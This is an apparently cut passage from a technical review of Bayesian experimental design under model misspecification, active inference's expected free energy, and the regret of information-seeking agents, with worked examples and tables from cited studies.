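Tang, Sloman and Kaski (2026), in *Representative, Informative, and De-Amplifying*, study models that can't represent the true relationship. In their simplest experiment, the truth is the curve $1 + 2x - 0.5x^2$, the model is a straight line, and the agent has to predict values for $x$ between $-4$ and $4$. If the truth were a line, measurements at the two ends would be the most informative, so the agent measures only there. If we ignore noise and the prior, its fitted line meets the curve at both ends and is 8 units too low in the middle. The average squared error is 34.1, compared with 5.7 for the best possible line, which an agent measuring at random points would gradually approach.

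Switching to information about predictions doesn't solve this, because under the straight-line model, measuring at the ends also gives the lowest average prediction error over the whole range.

Tang and colleagues split the average squared error into three parts:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\hat f - f^\star)^2\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[(\bar f - f^\star)^2\big] + \mathbb{E}\big[(\hat f - \bar f)^2\big] + 2\,\mathbb{E}\big[(\bar f - f^\star)(\hat f - \bar f)\big]$$

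Here $f^\star$ is the truth, $\bar f$ is the best function the model can represent, and $\hat f$ is the function the agent learned. More data can't reduce the first part. The last part is negative when the two kinds of error partly cancel. For example, if $\bar f$ is 2 units too high at some point and $\hat f$ is 1 unit below $\bar f$, the squared error there is $4 + 1 - 4 = 1$.

The R-IDeA method multiplies the expected information gain by two factors. One favours measurements that make the data resemble the cases the agent must predict. The other favours points where the learned function disagrees with a second function. The method fits this second function to the same data but pushes it away from the first. In simulations of curve fitting, locating sound sources and tracking a drug in the blood, R-IDeA had the lowest error when the model was wrong.

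The reason is less clear. In the last two tasks, R-IDeA's data resembled the test cases less than any other method's data did, so representativeness can't explain the result. In the straight-line task, cancelling errors can't directly explain it either, because the third part of the error over the test cases is zero for every straight line.

When the model had the right shape, all the methods in the curve-fitting task ended with similar errors, so the repair reduced accuracy only slightly. But it requires knowing the test cases in advance and tuning several settings. Tang and colleagues found that these settings affect one another, and left choosing them automatically to future work.

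### Giving suspicious data less weight

In *Robust Experimental Design via Generalised Bayesian Inference*, Barlas, Sloman and Kaski (2025) deal with faulty readings and wrong noise levels by replacing the likelihood with a loss function that gives less weight to readings far from the model's predictions. The same loss determines both how the agent updates its beliefs and how much it expects to learn from a measurement.

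In their drug experiment, the agent chose when to take one blood sample from each of five patients, to learn how the body absorbs and removes a drug. The table shows the distance between the predicted and true distributions of drug levels, averaged over 100 runs, where zero is a perfect match. In the "faulty readings" column, each reading had a 50% chance of being too low.

| Method | Correct model | Faulty readings | Wrong noise level |
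|---|---|---|---|
| Standard information gain and update | 0.11 | 0.52 | 0.24 |
| Robust information gain and update | 0.35 | 0.37 | 0.20 |
| Standard information gain, robust update | 0.37 | 0.40 | 0.24 |
| Random sampling times, robust update | 0.43 | 0.42 | 0.28 |
| R-IDeA | 0.11 | 1.35 | 0.50 |

With a correct model, the robust method's distance was about three times as large as the standard method's, because the robust method learned too slowly from good data. With faulty readings, the robust method did clearly better than the standard one. Most of that improvement came from the update. Replacing only the update lowered the distance from 0.52 to 0.40, and also choosing the sampling times robustly lowered it to 0.37. R-IDeA did very badly with faulty readings, perhaps because it has no way to give them less weight. A method meant to correct for a model with the wrong shape may therefore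 do harm when the problem is bad data.

The robust method, however, had a larger root mean square difference between predicted and true values than the standard method in all three columns, for example 3.03 against 1.92 with faulty readings. Barlas and colleagues put more weight on the distance between distributions because it also reflects whether the predictions have the right spread. This is reasonable, but someone who mainly needs accurate individual predictions might prefer the standard method.

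Results in the other experiments varied. In a task about people's preferences between baskets of goods, random questions combined with a robust update had the lowest prediction error when the model was correct, so choosing informative questions didn't reduce the error further. In a task about finding two hidden objects, standard design still did well when the assumed noise level was moderately wrong.

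Robustness also depends heavily on when the agent starts to treat readings as suspicious. In a straight-line task where the true line was far from what the prior suggested, an earlier rule for setting this threshold tightened it too soon. The agent dismissed good data as errors even though the noise model was correct, and its distance was 0.94, against 0.13 for the standard method. Barlas and colleagues tighten the threshold more gradually, which lowered the distance to 0.08. Their rule requires someone to choose three settings and a learning rate, and they have no general method for choosing the learning rate.

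### Planning for the worst plausible model

Abdulsamad, Iqbal and colleagues (2026), in *Maximin Robust Bayesian Experimental Design*, treat design as a game. An imaginary opponent may change the model to make the agent's measurements as uninformative as possible, but only within a limited distance of the original, measured by KL divergence. The agent picks the design that does best against this opponent. The solution is to raise the likelihood to a power $\alpha$ between 0 and 1 when updating:

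$$q(\theta \mid x) \propto p(\theta)\, p(x \mid \theta)^{\alpha}$$

With $\alpha = 1$ this is the ordinary Bayesian update, and as $\alpha$ approaches 0 the agent ignores the data. The corresponding score for designs is a generalised form of mutual information, which also shrinks towards zero as $\alpha$ does.

In the example with two instruments, $\alpha = 0.05$ gives A's reading the correct weight. But the score for an instrument with assumed noise variance $\sigma^2$ is $\frac{1}{2}\log_2(1 + \alpha/\sigma^2)$, which is higher for A than for B whatever the value of $\alpha$, so the agent still picks A. Lowering trust equally across the whole model doesn't show which part of it is wrong.

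Abdulsamad and colleagues tested the method on two problems where the data varied more than the model assumed. In a straight-line task, strong caution slightly lowered the error of the best designs, from 0.257 to 0.247. In a simulated trial of two versions of a product on 100 people, the error fell from 0.106 to 0.071. The standard design put 41 people in group A and 59 in group B, but the robust design with the lowest error put all 100 in group B. That lowers the average error of the estimates, but someone who wants to know which version is better would learn nothing new about version A.

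Abdulsamad and colleagues warn that planning for the worst case can make designs too cautious, and the agent has to fix $\alpha$ before seeing any data. In the instrument example, if A's noise variance really were 0.1, using $\alpha = 0.05$ would be too cautious and would leave an average squared error of 0.46 instead of 0.09.

### What has to hold for information gain to transfer

Maximising information gain serves its purpose if three conditions hold. First, the later forecast or decision depends on the unknown quantity in the information-gain formula. Second, the agent plans far enough ahead to value measurements that are useful only together. Third, some setting of the model's parameters comes close to the truth both where the agent measures and where it will use the results.

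Before the agent starts, a designer can often decide which unknown it should learn about. A proof of diminishing returns would justify a greedy agent. Without one, planning slightly further ahead may be enough. In the two-switch example, planning two steps ahead solves the problem, but the number of plans to compare grows quickly with each extra step.

The agent can't check its model by looking at its information gain, because the same model produces that number. It has to compare predictions with new data. If instrument A were as precise as the model assumes, the difference between two readings of the same quantity would have a variance of 0.2. The actual variance is 4, so a few repeated readings would expose the damage. An agent whose model treats the noise level as known gets no information gain for discovering that the assumed level is wrong, so the designer has to schedule such checks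 separately or make the noise level one of the unknowns.

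## Expected free energy and the cases in which it does not explore

Active inference began as a theory in neuroscience. An active inference agent keeps a model of how hidden states of the world produce its observations. It updates its beliefs by minimising *variational free energy*, an upper bound on the surprise of what it has just observed. To plan, it has to account for observations it hasn't made yet, so it usually scores plans by their *expected free energy*. The designer supplies preferences as a probability distribution that gives high probability to the observations the agent should seek.

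### One score, two forms

Let $x$ be the hidden state, $o$ the observation and $\pi$ the plan. $Q$ stands for the agent's predictions and beliefs, and $\tilde p$ for a version of its model biased towards what it prefers. The expected free energy of the plan is

$$G(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{Q(o,x\mid\pi)}\big[\ln Q(x\mid\pi) - \ln \tilde p(o,x)\big]$$

The biased model is the preference $\tilde p(o)$ times the exact belief $p(x \mid o)$ that an observation would justify. The agent usually has only an approximation of that belief, $Q(x \mid o)$. Substituting it gives the first common form:

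$$G(\pi) \approx \underbrace{-\mathbb{E}\big[\ln \tilde p(o)\big]}_{\text{preference cost}} - \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(Q(x\mid o)\,\|\,Q(x\mid\pi)\big)\big]}_{\text{information about the hidden state}}$$

The substitution leaves out the average KL divergence from the approximate belief to the exact one, so the true $G$ is never below this expression. *Generative models, linguistic communication and active inference* therefore writes the first form as an inequality.

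If the beliefs are exact, the information term equals $H(o) - H(o \mid x)$. The preference cost equals $H(o)$ plus the divergence between predicted and preferred observations. The two copies of $H(o)$ cancel, which leaves the second form:

$$G(\pi) = \underbrace{D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(Q(o\mid\pi)\,\|\,\tilde p(o)\big)}_{\text{risk}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[H(o\mid x)\big]}_{\text{ambiguity}}$$

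Suppose a robot can watch one of two lamps, and its preferences give green a probability of 80% and red 20%. A hidden switch is equally likely to be up or down. Lamp A is green 80% of the time, whatever the switch's position. Lamp B is green if the switch is up and red if it is down. Lamp A's expected surprisal under the robot's preferences is 0.50 nats, and it gives no information, so its score is 0.50. Lamp B's expected surprisal is 0.92 nats, but it gives 0.69 nats of information, so its score is 0.22. The robot watches lamp B because its score is lower, even though it will see green less often. In the second form, lamp A has no risk and an ambiguity of 0.50, while lamp B has a risk of 0.22 and no ambiguity.

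### Hidden states and parameters

The robot learns the position of a switch, which is a hidden state. It may also be unsure how its world works, for example how reliable a lamp is. If $\theta$ stands for such unknown parameters, the total information splits into two parts:

$$I(x,\theta;o) = I(x;o) + I(\theta;o\mid x)$$

The second part is the parameter information gain. A driver gains this kind of information by pressing an unfamiliar pedal and learning how the car responds, rather than by reading a road sign and learning where the car is. As before, it is zero if the model treats the parameters as known.

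This difference also affects what happens when an agent maximises each part. Parameters usually stay fixed, so an agent that gains more information about them ends up less uncertain. But a hidden state can change, so an agent can increase its information gain by first making the state harder to predict.

### Why its defenders expect exploration

One argument for expected free energy is that the same formula produces both exploration and goal-seeking, so nobody has to add a curiosity bonus by hand. *Inferring What to Do (And What Not to)* adds that exploration and exploitation overlap, because the information term and the risk term both contain the entropy of the predicted observations. An agent that matches varied preferences will therefore also tend to make varied observations.

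The balance still depends on how strong the designer makes the robot's preferences. If the preferred probability of green is 99% instead of 80%, lamp A scores 0.93 and lamp B scores 1.61, so the robot stops looking for information.

A second argument is based on consistency. According to the free energy principle, every self-sustaining system acts to keep its free energy low. An agent that expected its plans to do anything else would contradict this principle, so it must choose plans that minimise future free energy. *A free energy principle for a particular physics* (2019) derives expected free energy differently. If the outcomes predicted under a plan settle into the system's long-run distribution, the plan's expected free energy is an upper limit on the plan's surprise.

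### Where the exploratory term comes from

The consistency argument assumes that expected free energy is what free energy becomes when one applies it to the future. Millidge, Tschantz and Buckley (2020), in *Whence the Expected Free Energy?*, dispute this. They keep the terms of variational free energy, make them depend on a plan and average over future observations. The result is the *free energy of the future*:

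$$\mathrm{FEF}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{Q(o,x\mid\pi)}\big[\ln Q(x\mid o) - \ln \tilde p(o,x)\big]$$

The free energy of the future differs from expected free energy only in its first term, which uses the belief after the observation instead of the prediction before it. As a result, expected free energy equals the free energy of the future minus the information gain. The exploratory term therefore comes from how expected free energy was defined, and minimising free energy in the future does not by itself require it.

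Millidge and colleagues go further and argue that the free energy of the future discourages exploration. It splits into a term for how well hidden states explain the preferred observations and a penalty on information gain. However, their appendix shows that with exact beliefs the whole score reduces to the preference cost, because the penalty cancels against part of the other term. The agent is then indifferent to information rather than averse to it. This hardly affects the question of where the exploratory term comes from, since an indifferent agent has no reason to explore either.

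They also compare the scores as bounds on the preference cost. The free energy of the future is never below the preference cost, so minimising it limits that cost. Expected free energy is below the preference cost whenever the information gain exceeds the error in the agent's beliefs, and minimising a lower bound does not limit the preference cost. In the lamp example, switching from A to B lowers expected free energy from 0.50 to 0.22 but raises the preference cost from 0.50 to 0.92.

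The usual reply is that exploration sacrifices something now for a benefit later, when there is little left to learn and the gap closes. Millidge and colleagues accept this as a practical reason, but point out that people give the same reason for hand-made curiosity bonuses. They say the long-run argument only moves the question to why another free energy, borrowed from physics, should be the objective. Some active inference researchers seem to agree that the term is a design choice. *Active Inference and Epistemic Value in Graphical Models* (2021) calls expected free energy "explicitly constructed to elicit information-seeking behavior".

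### A replacement that ignores noise

Millidge and colleagues propose a different score, the *free energy of the expected future*. It is the divergence between what the agent predicts and what it wants:

$$\mathrm{FEEF}(\pi) = D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(Q(o,x\mid\pi)\,\|\,\tilde p(o,x)\big)$$

This objective has a clear meaning, and it becomes ordinary variational free energy once the observation is known, so an agent can use it for both perception and planning. It contains the same information term as expected free energy, so Millidge and colleagues expect it to produce the same exploratory behaviour. They also expect an extra push towards states with unpredictable observations.

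With exact beliefs, expected free energy is risk plus ambiguity, and that extra push subtracts the ambiguity, leaving only risk. The table compares the three scores in nats, where lower is better.

| Score | Lamp A (random) | Lamp B (shows the switch) | Robot watches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free energy of the future | 0.50 | 0.92 | A |
| Expected free energy | 0.50 | 0.22 | B |
| Free energy of the expected future | 0 | 0.22 | A |

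With the new score, the robot watches a lamp it learns nothing from, because the lamp's random colours match the preferred proportions. A better estimate or model wouldn't change this choice, so the choice comes from the formula. Two scores with the same information term can lead to different exploration if another term in one of them cancels it.

### Adding the term as a prior

Part of the difficulty is that variational free energy compares beliefs with a model of the world, and such a model doesn't include preferences. *Realising Synthetic Active Inference Agents, Part I* (2023) makes this point about the goal distribution in expected free energy.

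*Expected Free Energy-based Planning as Variational Inference* (2025) therefore explicitly adds the missing pieces to the model, which are a prior for preferred future states and *epistemic priors* that favour informative plans. The variational free energy of the extended model then equals the average expected free energy of the agent's plans, plus a cost for changing its beliefs. *A Message Passing Realization of Expected Free Energy Minimization* (2025) applies this result to models that factorise into separate time steps, and finds that planning in them has the same computational complexity as ordinary inference.

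This is a good answer to the complaint that planning and perception need unrelated objectives. It does less to explain the origin of the exploratory term, because the term now comes from the epistemic priors, and the theorem specifies which priors to choose to get it.

### When every action is equally informative

Even with the term in place, it may have no effect on what an agent does. Suppose a robot on a line chooses a push $u$, which moves it from $x$ to $x' = x + u + \text{noise}$. It then gets a reading of $x'$ with noise of variance $R$. All the noise is normally distributed and the robot knows every parameter. If its uncertainty about $x'$ before the reading has variance $P$, the reading has variance $P + R$. A normal distribution with variance $v$ has entropy $\frac{1}{2}\ln(2\pi e v)$, so

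$$I(x';o) = \tfrac{1}{2}\ln\big(2\pi e(P+R)\big) - \tfrac{1}{2}\ln(2\pi e R) = \tfrac{1}{2}\ln\!\left(1 + \frac{P}{R}\right)$$

The push doesn't appear in the result because it shifts the centre of the robot's belief without changing its width. With $P = R = 1$, a reading gives 0.35 nats of information whether the robot stays still or travels a kilometre.

Planning further ahead doesn't help, because the robot learns the same amount from its readings under every plan. Whatever its value, a reading reduces the variance from $P$ to $PR/(P+R)$, here from 1 to 0.5. If each move adds noise of variance 0.5, the variance returns to 1 before the next reading, which again gives 0.35 nats.

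Koudahl, Kouw and de Vries (2021), in *On Epistemics in Expected Free Energy for Linear Gaussian State Space Models*, derive this for linear systems with any number of variables. In a two-dimensional test, the information stayed at 1.39 nats when the average push in each direction changed from 1 to 10.

In this model, every place is equally good for taking a reading, so the robot has nothing to gain by exploring. If the real sensor works better in some places, the error is in the model, which leaves that out, and not in the formula or the calculation.

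### More information, less knowledge

Actions can also differ in how random they are. When Koudahl and colleagues gave the agent a less precise push, the information term rose from 1.39 to 1.61 nats, because the agent was less sure of its position before the reading and so had more to learn from it. But the variance left in each direction after the reading also rose, from 0.75 to 0.80. An agent that maximised only the information term would choose the less precise push and end up less certain of its position.

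The effect is stronger if actions multiply the state instead of adding to it. In another test, the agent could multiply its position by 0.1, 1, 10 or 100. The information gain rose from 0.70 nats for the smallest factor to 9.21 for the largest, while the remaining variance doubled from about 0.5 to about 1. The large factor does reveal the earlier position very precisely. But if the target is to know the current state, the fault lies in the formula, because it rewards the drop in uncertainty regardless of how much uncertainty remains.

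### Does the full score explore?

Koudahl and colleagues then added preferences. The agent started near 1 in each of two directions and preferred observations around 3, with a variance of 3. It could multiply its position by 1, 2, 3 or 4. The values are in nats, and rounding accounts for small differences.

| Factor | Preference cost | Information | Expected free energy | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
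| 1 | 5.27 | 1.10 | 4.17 | 1.33 |
| 2 | 5.27 | 1.79 | 3.48 | 0.64 |
| 3 | 6.60 | 2.40 | 4.21 | 1.37 |
| 4 | 9.27 | 2.89 | 6.38 | 3.54 |

The agent picks a factor of 2 and stops short of its goal, because a factor of 3 would make its position too uncertain. In every row, expected free energy exceeds the risk by 2.84, which is the ambiguity and depends only on the sensor noise. Minimising expected free energy is therefore the same as minimising risk, which is known as *KL control*. Koudahl and colleagues conclude that expected free energy does not drive exploration in linear-Gaussian systems, whichever way the actions work.

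An agent that minimised only the preference cost would be indifferent between factors 1 and 2, which both have a preference cost of 5.27. The information term breaks the tie in favour of 2. KL control also chooses 2, because risk already contains the entropy of the predicted observations. The table therefore shows that expected free energy adds nothing to KL control here, but it does not show that information has no influence on the choice. When the pushes are equally precise, the information term is the same for every action, so information has no influence whether the agent is compared with KL control or with an agent that minimises only the preference cost.

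### Changes that restore a preference

Expected free energy again favors informative actions if actions affect how much the agent can learn. *State-Dependent Observation Noise Reintroduces Epistemic Value in Linear-Gaussian Active Inference* (Corva, 2026) changes only the sensor, so that its noise variance at position $x$ is $1 + x^2$. The robot starts near 0, and its position estimate has a variance of 2 before the reading. If it stays, the noise variance is 1 and the reading gives 0.55 nats of information. If it moves to 2, the noise variance is 5 and the reading gives 0.17 nats. Ambiguity now differs between actions, so expected free energy no longer ranks them the same way as KL control.

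In this example, the information term favors keeping the robot where it is. A better sensor at the start gives an agent no reason to visit new places, so restoring its preference for information may not make it explore.

Corva's agent also approximates the noise by calculating it only at the position where it expects to be, although its real position is uncertain. It is not known whether the same effect appears in the exact beliefs. With several sensors, a move can also improve one reading and worsen another so that the total information stays the same, but this takes very precise tuning.

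Control engineers studied the same problem decades earlier under the name *dual control*, in which a controller steers a system and tests it to learn more. If actions can't affect the accuracy of later estimates, a controller for a linear system with quadratic costs can treat its best estimate as the truth. Corva identifies the constant information term with this older condition.

Unknown parameters can also restore a preference. Suppose the robot doesn't know the strength of its motor, so that $x' = x + \theta u + \text{noise}$, and its belief about $\theta$ has variance 1. With the other variances equal to 1 as before, not pushing gives no information about the motor, while a push of 3 gives 0.85 nats. Since the sensor noise is still constant, this preference would appear in the risk term, as it did with the multipliers.

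### A deep agent that keeps pressing down

Exact calculations like these aren't possible for an agent that sees images. In *Deconstructing deep active inference*, Champion, Grześ and colleagues (2023) reviewed earlier agents that combine active inference with neural networks and argued that none was a complete implementation. For example, one minimised variational free energy summed over time instead of expected free energy. Another replaced a KL divergence between beliefs with the squared distance between their averages, which ignores how confident the beliefs are.

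Champion and colleagues therefore built an agent one part at a time. They began with an encoder, which turns an image into a belief about the hidden state, and a decoder, which turns a state back into an image. They then added a transition network to predict the next state from an action, a critic to score actions, and finally a policy network to choose them. For the last two versions, they tried five definitions of expected free energy and three ways of selecting actions. They also compared the agents with the reinforcement learning method DQN.

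The task used simple pictures of a square, an ellipse or a heart. The agent could move the shape up, down, left or right, eight positions at a time. It had to bring squares to the bottom left corner and the other shapes to the bottom right. Each agent trained for 500,000 steps.

Only agents that maximised reward solved the task. To find out why, Champion and colleagues compared two versions of the agent with a critic, one maximising reward and one minimising expected free energy, which differed only in the information term. The two learned very similar internal representations, but the transition network of the agent minimising expected free energy made confident predictions only for the action "down". Champion and colleagues infer that this agent almost always chose "down" and collected too little data about the other actions. The reward-maximising agent kept using left and right, which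 the task requires.

Their explanation is that the information term pulled the transition network's prediction and the encoder's belief together. By repeating one action, the agent learned to predict its result accurately, which kept the divergence between the prediction and the belief small. "Down" was the best action to repeat because its average reward was zero, while the other actions had negative averages.

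On that description, the term did the opposite of what the formula specifies. The encoder outputs the belief after seeing the image, and the transition network outputs the prediction made before seeing it. Expected free energy rewards a large divergence between the two, since a large change in belief means the agent has learned something. A term that keeps the divergence small rewards predictability, as the penalty in the free energy of the future does.

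Reversing the sign wouldn't necessarily fix the problem. The divergence measures information only if both distributions are correct beliefs from the same model, and two separately learned networks can produce inconsistent distributions. Suppose the transition network predicts a position of 0 and the encoder outputs 1, both with a variance of 0.01. The divergence is 50 nats, although the image has made the agent no more certain. An agent rewarded for this divergence would seek out places where its networks' outputs conflict, and would have no incentive to correct the conflict.

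The approximation is therefore the most likely cause. The experiment doesn't test whether exact information gain would have led the agent to explore, and it covers only one task. The evidence about "down" is also partly indirect, because it comes from the network's confidence. Counting the actions and calculating the exact information gain in a smaller version of the task would show whether the problem lies in the estimate or the formula. The journal version, *Deconstructing Deep Active Inference* (2024), still describes the right form of the information term for deep agents as an open question.

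## The regret of agents that seek information

The information term made the agent that kept pressing "down" worse at its task. Designers usually add information gain to a task reward because they expect an agent that knows more to earn more. We can check whether this works by measuring *regret*, the total reward the agent loses over time compared with an agent that knew the best policy from the start. An agent that loses the same amount in every episode has linear regret. If regret grows only as the square root of the number of episodes, the average loss per episode shrinks towards zero.

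### Bonuses that cover the likely error

Underestimating an action's reward is more dangerous than overestimating it. An agent that overestimates an action will take it, get less reward than expected and correct the estimate. But if the agent underestimates the best action, it may stop taking it and so get no new data to correct the mistake.

The standard remedy is to add a bonus to each action's estimated value, at least as large as the likely underestimate. This bonus is called a *confidence width*, and it is *valid* if it covers the underestimates with high probability. When it does, the best action's score (its estimate plus its width) is at least its true value, so the agent chooses another action only if that action's score is at least as high. Either the other action is good too, or its score is high because its width is large, and the width shrinks as the agent takes the action.

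A valid width cannot shrink faster than the error it must cover. Suppose an action has two equally likely outcomes, with rewards of 1 and 0. After $n$ visits, two standard errors of the average reward equal $1/\sqrt{n}$, but the parameter information gain from one more visit is only about $1/(2n)$ nats, which shrinks faster.

| Visits | Error to cover | Information gain | Weight needed | Square root of the gain |
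|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 | 0.005 nats | 20 | 0.07 |
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 0.00005 nats | 200 | 0.007 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001 | 0.0000005 nats | 2,000 | 0.0007 |

No constant weight is large enough for every row, because information gain shrinks like the square of the error. The square root of the gain shrinks at the same rate as the error, and multiplying it by 1.4 makes it at least as large as the error in all three rows. Visit-count bonuses of $1/\sqrt{N}$ also shrink at this rate. Information-directed sampling instead accounts for the mismatch by squaring the regret before dividing it by the information gain.

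Suppose an agent knows that one lever always pays 0.5. A second lever pays 1 with probability 0.55 and otherwise pays nothing, so it is better on average. The agent tests the second lever 100 times and gets only 45 payments. A result this low or lower has a probability of about 3%. With a weight of 1 on information gain, the second lever's score is 0.455, so the agent picks the first. It learns nothing from pulling that lever, so the scores never change and it loses an average of 0.05 per pull forever. With a weight of 20, the second lever's score is 0.55, so the agent keeps pulling it and has a chance to correct its estimate.

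### Active inference compared with Bayes-UCBVI

Kandemir and Çelikok (2026), in *What Information Buys in Active Inference*, study this problem in worlds with finitely many states whose dynamics the agent must learn. They compare active inference with Bayes-UCBVI, a reinforcement learning method from 2022. Bayes-UCBVI keeps a probability distribution over the possible dynamics and scores each action with a high quantile of its value under that distribution. The method's confidence width is the difference between that quantile and the average value, and it shrinks as $1/\sqrt{n}$.

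Both agents start with the same prior and update it in the same way. The versions that always take the highest-scoring action differ only in the exploration bonus, so any difference in their guarantees comes from using information gain instead of a confidence width.

For any fixed weight on parameter information gain, there is a world with four states, two actions and two-step episodes in which the agent has at least a 1/24 chance of permanently abandoning the best action. Its expected regret therefore grows linearly with the number of episodes, $K$. Reducing regret to the order of $\sqrt{K}$ requires a weight that grows at least roughly as $\sqrt{K}$. This matches the table, where a hundred times as many visits require ten times the weight.

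Raising the gain to any fixed power between one half and one leads to the same permanent mistake. With a power below one half, the result shrinks too slowly, so the agent explores too much. With the fourth root, for example, regret can grow at least as fast as $K^{3/4}$.

The usual active inference agent also rewards itself for information about hidden states. When it can observe the state directly, this term equals the entropy of the predicted next state. An action that leads to one of two states with equal probability therefore gets a bonus of 0.69 nats every time, even if the agent already knows the odds. If the bonus has a weight of 1, the agent prefers this action to a predictable one whose reward is 0.5 higher. This is the noisy television problem again, and it causes linear regret even if the agent knows the dynamics and rewards perfectly.

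The agent also picks its actions partly at random, with a fixed preference for higher scores, so it never stops taking bad actions. Kandemir and Çelikok prove that this causes linear regret in every world where each starting state offers a wrong choice. The proof also applies to agents without an information term, so it is not evidence against information gain. The guaranteed loss can also be tiny. In a typical setting with two actions, the minimum probability of each is 0.9% for two-step episodes and about $2 \times 10^{-18}$ for twenty-step episodes.

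### The square-root correction

The corrected agent, *calibrated active inference*, drops the term for hidden states and always takes the action with the highest score. Its bonus is

$$2\,\mathrm{span}(V)\,\sqrt{\ell\, I} \;+\; \text{a smaller term that shrinks as } 1/n$$

where $I$ is the parameter information gain and $\mathrm{span}(V)$ is the difference between the highest and lowest values of the possible next states. The factor $\ell$ grows only with the logarithm of quantities such as the number of visits.

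The square root comes from Pinsker's inequality. If the KL divergence between two distributions is $D$ nats, the average of any quantity differs between them by at most its span times $\sqrt{D/2}$. In the two-outcome example, a gain of 0.005 nats corresponds to a difference of 0.05, which is one standard error after 100 visits.

Kandemir and Çelikok prove that the corrected bonus is a valid width. If the agent's states lose nothing relevant about the world, then after enough steps, and ignoring logarithmic factors, its regret is with high probability at most of order

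$$H^{3/2}\sqrt{\Gamma X A T}$$

for $X$ states, $A$ actions, $H$ steps per episode and $T$ steps in total. The extra factor $\Gamma$ is the largest number of states that a single action can lead to. The corresponding bound for Bayes-UCBVI is the same without $\Gamma$, so if an action can lead to 16 states, the bound for calibrated active inference is four times as high.

The extra regret arises because information gain covers uncertainty about every outcome's probability, while an action's value depends on only one weighted average of those probabilities. Suppose an action leads to one of 100 equally likely rooms, half of which pay 1, and the agent has taken it 10,000 times. The standard error of the average payment is 0.005. The information gain is also about 0.005 nats, because the agent has to learn the probabilities of all 100 rooms. Pinsker's inequality converts this into a bonus of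 0.05, which is about ten times as large as it needs to be.

Both results are upper bounds, so the actual difference in regret could be smaller. But they give no reason to prefer information gain when the reward stays the same. The correction also makes the original method much less attractive, because a single fixed exchange rate between information and reward no longer works.

### Goals chosen after seeing the data

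The wider bonus becomes useful if someone chooses the reward after looking at the agent's data. Suppose that, in the example with 100 rooms, an adversary knows the true probabilities and gives a reward of 1 only in the rooms the agent has reached less often than expected. About half the rooms qualify, and the true chance of reaching one of them is about 50%, but the estimate from the agent's data is about 46%. The error is eight times the ordinary standard error because the adversary has picked rooms whose errors all have the same sign.

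A width of four standard errors, 0.02, would be ample for a goal chosen in advance, but here it gives the action a score of only 0.48. If a second action gives a reward of 0.49 for certain, the agent takes it and gets no new data about the first. The adversary can then set the same goal again, and the agent will make the same mistake. The width of 0.05 from Pinsker's inequality covers the error for this and every other choice of rooms, because information gain does not depend on which rooms give reward.

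Kandemir and Çelikok prove that Bayes-UCBVI can fail in this way, with regret that is linear up to a logarithmic factor. Calibrated active inference with a uniform prior avoids the failure. This comparison is harder to interpret than the earlier one because the two agents now have different priors as well as different widths.

Having to cope with every possible goal still increases an agent's regret. In the hardest worlds constructed, with $S$ states, goals chosen from the data multiply the regret of even the best possible agent by about $S^{1/4}$. For agents that ignore past goals, the factor is about $\sqrt{S}$, and calibrated active inference achieves this. With 10,000 states, the factors are about 10 and 100.

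Past goals help because an adversary who knows the true probabilities reveals something about them by choosing a goal. If a goal gives reward only in certain rooms, the agent can infer that it has probably underestimated the probabilities of those rooms. Active inference treats preferences as given, so it cannot learn from this evidence.

People who set a robot's tasks without looking at its records are not adversaries in this sense, and goals fixed in advance carry no such penalty. The result is more relevant to agents that choose their own goals from experience, because Bayes-UCBVI can also fail under a rule that uses only the agent's own data. Even for these agents, older methods known as $\ell_1$ confidence sets, which limit the total error in all the outcome probabilities at once, protect against every goal in much the same way as information gain.

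### Curiosity about appearances

An agent with a camera has to decide which images show the same situation. A rule that groups images this way is called a *state abstraction*. Active inference can learn one by predicting observations, which gives the agent a reason to seek information about what each situation looks like.

Suppose a robot can visit a workshop that gives a high reward or a gallery that gives a lower reward and shows a different picture each time. The robot already knows which images belong to which room, where its actions lead and what reward each room gives. It still learns from each new picture how often different pictures appear in the gallery, so it gets an information reward for going there. Kandemir and Çelikok prove that an agent can lose reward in this way in proportion to the number of episodes, as long as there are slightly more than twice as many possible observations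 as episodes. For 1,000 episodes, 2,002 observations are enough. The weight on information must also be large enough. If the rooms differ in reward by 0.1, a weight of about 1.1 is sufficient.

The information is real and the agent can calculate it correctly, but it is useless for the task, like the 20-bit serial number in the lever example, so the fault is in how the reward is defined. The proof gives a loss only up to roughly the number of possible observations, so the problem could end in a small world, but a camera can produce practically unlimited images.

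Having the agent predict its own labels instead of images removes this curiosity but creates another problem. Suppose a charger is on the left at one junction and on the right at another, and an abstraction labels both "junction". Turning either way leads to a "corridor", so the abstraction predicts its own labels perfectly, but the robot cannot learn which way to turn. Kandemir and Çelikok prove that agents choosing abstractions by this kind of score can have linear regret no matter how they explore.

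They recommend judging abstractions by how well they predict reward and future value. A robot using the merged label would then detect that the same turn only sometimes reaches the charger. An existing algorithm of this kind, GOLF, has regret of order $\sqrt{T}$ if one of the candidate abstractions is correct and rewards depend only on the states it distinguishes. Judging abstractions this way again makes them depend on a task, which an agent exploring without a reward does not have.

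### Sufficient curiosity

Eight months earlier, Li, Parashar and colleagues (2026), in *Curiosity is Knowledge*, had reached what looks like the opposite conclusion. They prove that an agent minimising expected free energy both learns the truth and keeps its regret under control, provided it is curious enough. At each step $t$, their agent picks the option $x$ with the highest

$$\lambda_t\, I(s; y \mid x) - \mathbb{E}\big[h_t(y)\big]$$

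where $s$ is the unknown, $y$ is the outcome and $\lambda_t$ is the weight on information. The function $h_t$ is the agent's estimate of how much it loses by getting outcome $y$ instead of the best one, and it is never negative. Curiosity is *sufficient* if

$$\lambda_t \ge \min_x \frac{\mathbb{E}[h_t(y)]}{I(s; y \mid x)}$$

In other words, at least one option's weighted information gain must be at least as large as its expected loss. For example, if one experiment has an expected loss of 0.2 and a gain of 0.1 nats, and another has a loss of 0.05 and a gain of 0.01 nats, the ratios of loss to gain are 2 and 5, so a weight of 2 is enough.

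In the proof, the option the agent picks scores at least as high as the one that meets the condition, so its weighted information is also at least as large as its expected loss. Summed over all the agent's steps, the expected loss is at most the largest weight times the total information gained. The agent can gain only as much information as there is to learn, so its total expected loss is limited too.

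Their first theorem concerns learning. It assumes that the unknown takes separate values, that the agent starts with a finite uncertainty of $H_0$ nats and that wrong hypotheses predict, on average, at least $A$ more loss than the true one. To bring the expected probability of all the wrong hypotheses down to $\varepsilon$, it is enough to take

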